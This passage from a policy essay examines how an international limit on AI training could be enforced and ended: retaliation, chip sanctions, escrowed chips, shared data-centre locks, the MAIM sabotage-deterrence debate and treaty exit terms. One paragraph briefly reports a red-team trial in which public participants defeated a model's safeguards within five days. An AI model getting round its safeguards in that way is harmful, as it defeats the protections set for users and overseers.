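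Matching retaliation means that the injured party exceeds the limit too. The violator then loses the benefit of its rival's restraint, provided the rival can restart before it falls too far behind. But retaliation brings back the danger the limit was supposed to reduce. In the first race example, the leader's payoff was about 63 under a limit and 56 from racing, so it would rather tolerate a breach that lowered its payoff by 5 than abandon the agreement. A violator that knew this could cheat a little at a time. A threat to respond in proportion, such as with one extra training run for each forbidden run, would be easier to believe than a threat to end the whole agreement.

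The other parties could also stop selling the violator AI chips and the machines that make them. This would do little to stop a breach already under way, because the violator's existing chips would keep working. A country with a million chips needs only 3 per cent of them for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cut-off would hurt more over several years, as rivals bought newer chips. It might also work better than a fine against a violator that had gained a moderate lead in AI, because even a country with excellent AI would need time to build chip factories. But the penalty would hurt China more than the United States, which depends less on foreign technology, and its effect on China would weaken as China's own chip industry grew.

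Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries are tempted to let a breach pass. One remedy is to commit to a response in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends this for theft of American AI models and attacks on American AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions among the responses. Under its proposal, the government would keep the detailed plan largely secret and publish a shorter, less specific warning. For a training limit, a published list of automatic penalties would probably be more credible, because a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel could less easily claim that the penalties were optional.

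### Chips and money in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its word. This could provide the kind of deposit described earlier. Patell and Guest discuss escrow as a way for the United States to promise not to abuse overwhelming power, and raise three difficulties.

The parties must decide when the third party should repay the deposit. If it does so on a fixed date, an aggressive country can wait until the next day to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the owner can use but never gets back. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and operate them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the third party could repay the deposit a set time after the United States reached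 an agreed level of AI, which would give its adversaries that time to negotiate or catch up.

Another difficulty is setting the size of the deposit. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive country may be politically impossible, and economic growth could later make it trivial. If AI multiplied a country's annual output tenfold, a deposit worth 2 per cent of that output would shrink to 0.2 per cent. The country could add to its deposit as its economy grew. Patell and Guest also mention, as a speculative option, depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts.

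The third difficulty is that a country with overwhelming power might take its deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on another country, so that the aggressor would have to strike both places at once.

These problems are smaller for a limit on training, because the violator does not yet have the AI it is trying to build. Losing chips would also slow the forbidden project. If a country kept 40 per cent of its chips abroad and lost them, a training run that would have taken 100 days on its whole stock would take 167 days on the rest. But both rivals would have to trust the host to seize the chips after a real breach and to leave them alone otherwise, even under pressure from a superpower.

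### Shared control of data centres

A more ambitious scheme would let each party stop forbidden training directly. In the favourable case that Finke describes, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key.

Withholding the key to locked chips can prevent a violation, rather than punish it afterwards as a fine does. The potential gain from a violation therefore matters less, and the injured party does not have to persuade its allies to join in sanctions. However, a government with its own engineers and physical possession of the chips might eventually remove the locks, which would end the protection. It could also train on hidden chips that never had locks.

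Shared control also gives each country a way to coerce the other. If hospitals and banks relied on the same chips, a rival could threaten to switch the chips off during an unrelated dispute over Taiwan. The parties could reduce this risk by fitting locks only to the clusters used for large training runs.

### The threat of sabotage

The most debated proposal can start without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

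They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that no promise of good behaviour would reassure them. Rivals would therefore prefer to attack the project before it succeeded. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. If each state expects this response, none should try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the standoff more stable by sparing acceptable uses of AI from attack, adding inspections and eventually giving the parties joint off-switches.

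#### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay written with Oscar Delaney, objects that MAIM lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event, the victim would know who was responsible, and it could almost certainly retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related point with a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

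(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify it. The threat of retaliation therefore makes it safe to wait. In the paper's model of an AI race, however, waiting is dangerous. The winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot strike back, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers that disaster too.

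*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to comparisons with mutual assured destruction (MAD) by arguing that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) does not rely on retaliation. Rivals act before the AI exists, so they do not need to survive its use. They also do not need to be identified, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This answers the comparison with MAD, but it makes timing more important, because a leader that has already succeeded may be able to block or punish sabotage. A large lead therefore undermines the threat.

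#### When would rivals attack?

Deterrence usually needs a red line, a point the other side knows it must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the institute behind the draft treaty described earlier, objects that this line comes very late. After that point, AI might progress too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Developers could also approach the line gradually, giving AI systems a slightly larger share of the research each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

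Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage could also show a developer what its rival would not tolerate, but the developer might respond by moving the project somewhere safer.

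MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. A compute cap would work as such a line because crossing it is a definite event. The drawback is that an earlier line forbids more activities, including many that would have been harmless.

Even a clear limit is hard to enforce if rivals cannot see who has broken it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to be able to see a breach before it can credibly threaten to punish one. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections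 later, which avoids the circularity only if espionage initially reveals enough to make the threat of sabotage credible.

#### Would sabotage stop a project?

Interference with a training run might destroy only the work done since the last saved copy of the model. MIRI also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two series of policy exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but the sabotage only slowed the projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think present-day projects are more fragile, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

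Developers could also strengthen their defences. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. To enforce a training limit, however, sabotage may only need to delay the violator. If a violator needs seven months to catch up and sabotage adds six, its rival has 13 months to restart its own training.

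Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely sabotage is to change the course of AI development. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. Raising each guess by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent.

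*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) is more dismissive and treats the thesis as an example of the hype about military AI.

#### A threat needs an assurance

A threat of sabotage changes a country's behaviour only if the country expects to be safe when it complies. In the inspection example, complying was worth 10, successful cheating 25 and getting caught −5. A forbidden project that rivals would wreck 80 per cent of the time is therefore worth only 1, and the country should comply. But its rivals might attack its data centres even if it complies, out of suspicion or to gain an advantage. If the country thinks the chance of this is above 60 per cent, it does better to carry on with the forbidden project.

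Compliance may also be unattractive in itself. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who argue that halting AI development is essentially as bad for a country as being sabotaged, because it loses its programme either way. In the example, compliance would then be worth −5, so the country would take its 20 per cent chance of success.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, because the racer has to spend money on defence and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions to everyone. This is a good case for sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it does not make compliance more attractive. Sparing ordinary AI services from attack would help, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and MIRI suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI. A treaty could also bar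 attacks until agreed inspectors have reported a breach.

#### A threat can also encourage hiding

If hiding the project cut the chance of sabotage from 80 to 40 per cent, continuing it would be worth 13, compared with 10 for complying. The threat of sabotage would then give parties a reason to hide their projects, which would make inspectors' work harder. Any verified limit also needs a register of data centres, which would double as a list of targets.

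Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. But developers have good reasons to protect themselves. Barnett and Scher point out that security would then have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage AI projects. Few governments would deliberately choose that level. *AI Security Priorities* proposes punishing states that attack American AI infrastructure, which is roughly the opposite approach.

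Two RAND essays seek stability without such vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience. If resilience made a rival's lead less threatening, a party would also gain less by cheating on a limit, and smaller penalties could deter it.

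### How would a limit end?

A country may refuse to sign a limit with no foreseeable end, however well the parties can enforce it. Finke studies how a compute cap might end, assuming that China and the members of NATO sign it while a few weaker AI powers stay outside. The study distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap when the parties meet it, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement.

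Finke begins with the exit terms of earlier treaties:

| Treaty | Term | Notice to withdraw | States that used the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least to the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made permanent | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
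| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | None |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1985, 1987) | Unlimited, with no exit for four years | One year | None |
| START (1991) | 15 years | Six months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited, with no exit for three years | One year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | None |

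Finke gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three. None of these treaties sets out when the parties would declare its purpose achieved and end it. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. An AI limit also needs terms for ending it, because most of its advocates hope to resume development once doing so is safe.

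#### What should count as safe enough?

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially. Preservation of sovereignty means a government can still leave if it changes its mind. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition, and precedent means similar conditions have worked before. Finke ranks them in that order. The table gives the ratings on the first three.

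| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must consent | Medium | Low | High | The cap may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Developers may prepare a burst of training |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Parties may dispute the reasons |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts disagree about what is enough |
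| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Opponents of relaxation could cause incidents |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | The parties still have to agree on them |

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores highest on accuracy but is hard to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap. But governments might reject its answer because they weigh the dangers differently or are more cautious than the experts.

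A narrower condition for relaxing the cap could require a powerful model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke cites a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards and none defeated them on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed the cap once a model passed the first test would have done so too early.

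Finke recommends imposing the cap before settling the conditions for relaxing it. The restrictions would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out those conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to approve its proposals. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research and left binding restrictions to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would impose restrictions from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

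The five-year deadline gives a side that wants to resume racing an advantage in the later talks, since it can refuse every proposed condition and wait. Finke suggests letting an agreed subset of the signatories approve the conditions. But that would not help if the United States or China refused, because a limit that left out either country would achieve little.

Finke's ranking of the criteria also depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would give more weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, so they might prefer a simple expiry date.

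#### Why four months' notice?

Finke would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The signatories want to be free to train larger models before the outsider catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. With a longer notice period, a signatory might still be bound when the outsider was ready to start training.

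*Exit, No Exit* (2010), by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, analysed the notice periods of 86 international agreements. Finke calculates that a four-month period would fall at the 28th percentile, so it is shorter than most but not unusual.

The figure depends on a cap near the size of today's frontier runs. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an outsider would need only about 290 chips, which it could install much faster. The same reasoning would give a notice period of weeks, leaving the other parties little time to respond. They could keep a longer period if they tracked chips well enough to see an outsider's preparations early. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

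### Exit terms as signals

An easy exit attracts hesitant parties but weakens their promise. Suppose a country sees a 70 per cent chance that a limit will be worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that events will turn it into a loss of 30. On average, the limit is worth −2 without an exit, so the country refuses to sign. If it can leave without loss when things go wrong, the average rises to 7 and it signs.

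Its rival must now allow for a 30 per cent chance that the country will leave. If the rival gains 10 while the limit lasts and loses 20 when its partner leaves without warning, the agreement's expected value to the rival is only 1. A notice period that lets the rival prepare, and cuts its loss to 2, raises that value to 6.4. Koremenos and Nau discuss withdrawal terms as an incentive to join a treaty, and notice keeps the other parties' losses small enough for them to accept those terms.

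The terms a government asks for also reveal something about its plans. Demanding the right to withdraw immediately suggests that it expects to leave in a hurry, though an honest government might demand the same because it fears someone outside the agreement or knows that its view of AI may change. A government that plans to leave openly would give something up by accepting a long notice period, since its rivals would have time to respond, but one that plans to cheat in secret and never give notice gives up nothing. Accepting a long notice period is therefore good evidence of restraint only if inspectors are likely to catch cheating.

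Making an agreement hard to leave can encourage cheating, because a government that cannot legally withdraw when the agreement becomes disadvantageous may stay in and break the rules. Finke expects this danger to be serious for a limit without technical enforcement.

#### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against long-range missiles. Either country could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, saying that the treaty hindered protection against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear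 missile agreement that had never entered into force.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years despite its exit clause, so such a clause need not make a promise worthless. But the United States judged for itself whether events were extraordinary enough to justify leaving, and leaving did it little harm at the time because it was far stronger than Russia. Some of the harm may have come much later. In 2018 Putin presented a new generation of nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built them anyway.

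#### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after inspectors had asked to visit two suspicious sites. It suspended the decision in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In an agreement with the United States the following year, it promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear reactors. The notice period gave the two sides time to bargain, but it also gave North Korea a deadline it could use to press for concessions.

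In January 2003 North Korea withdrew again and claimed that only one day of the original notice remained. Many states do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite severe United Nations sanctions, which remain in force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let a member acquire nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and then leave. An AI limit could have the same flaw if it rewarded compliance by making chips easier to buy. The draft by Scher and colleagues would do this by presuming approval for chip sales between parties. A country could stockpile chips, give notice that it was leaving, and start the training that the limit had prohibited. Offering access that the other parties can cut off, such as rented computing power, would avoid this.

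### One treaty or many small steps?

A comprehensive treaty settles every issue at once, so it can combine concessions that neither side would make separately, such as access to American chips in exchange for Chinese acceptance of inspectors. It also leaves fewer gaps for developers to exploit. But the negotiators have to resolve every dispute before anyone slows down, and each party takes on all of its risk on the first day.

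In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one rival should announce a small concession, carry it out and invite the other to respond in kind. If the other did so, both could go further. Because each step is small, no single betrayal gains much. If an agreement is worth 10 to a party that complies and 25 to one that cheats, cheating brings an extra 15. If the parties divide the agreement into five equal steps, cheating on the first brings an extra 3 but forfeits the other four, which are worth 8 to a party that complies.

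This protection weakens near the end. On the last step there is nothing left to lose by cheating, so an opportunist would cheat. A rival that foresaw this would refuse to take the last step. That would remove the reason to behave on the step before, and so on back to the first. The parties can avoid this by leaving the number of steps open, or by relying on inspectors and penalties for the later steps.

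Governments can take small steps very quickly. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The START treaty, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. But neither government could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed them. Both governments also had a strong common interest in keeping the smaller Soviet weapons out of the wrong hands as the Soviet Union broke up.

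For AI, the two governments could start with the exchange of data-centre lists and visits suggested earlier, and then each delay one training run. An American president could take many of these steps without asking the Senate to approve a treaty, though the next president could reverse them just as easily. The main drawback is that this approach takes time. Algorithms keep improving, so a cap agreed two years later would have to be much lower to prevent the same systems from being built. Steps that restrict only the two countries would also leave outsiders free to catch up, and bringing them in would eventually require something closer to a treaty.
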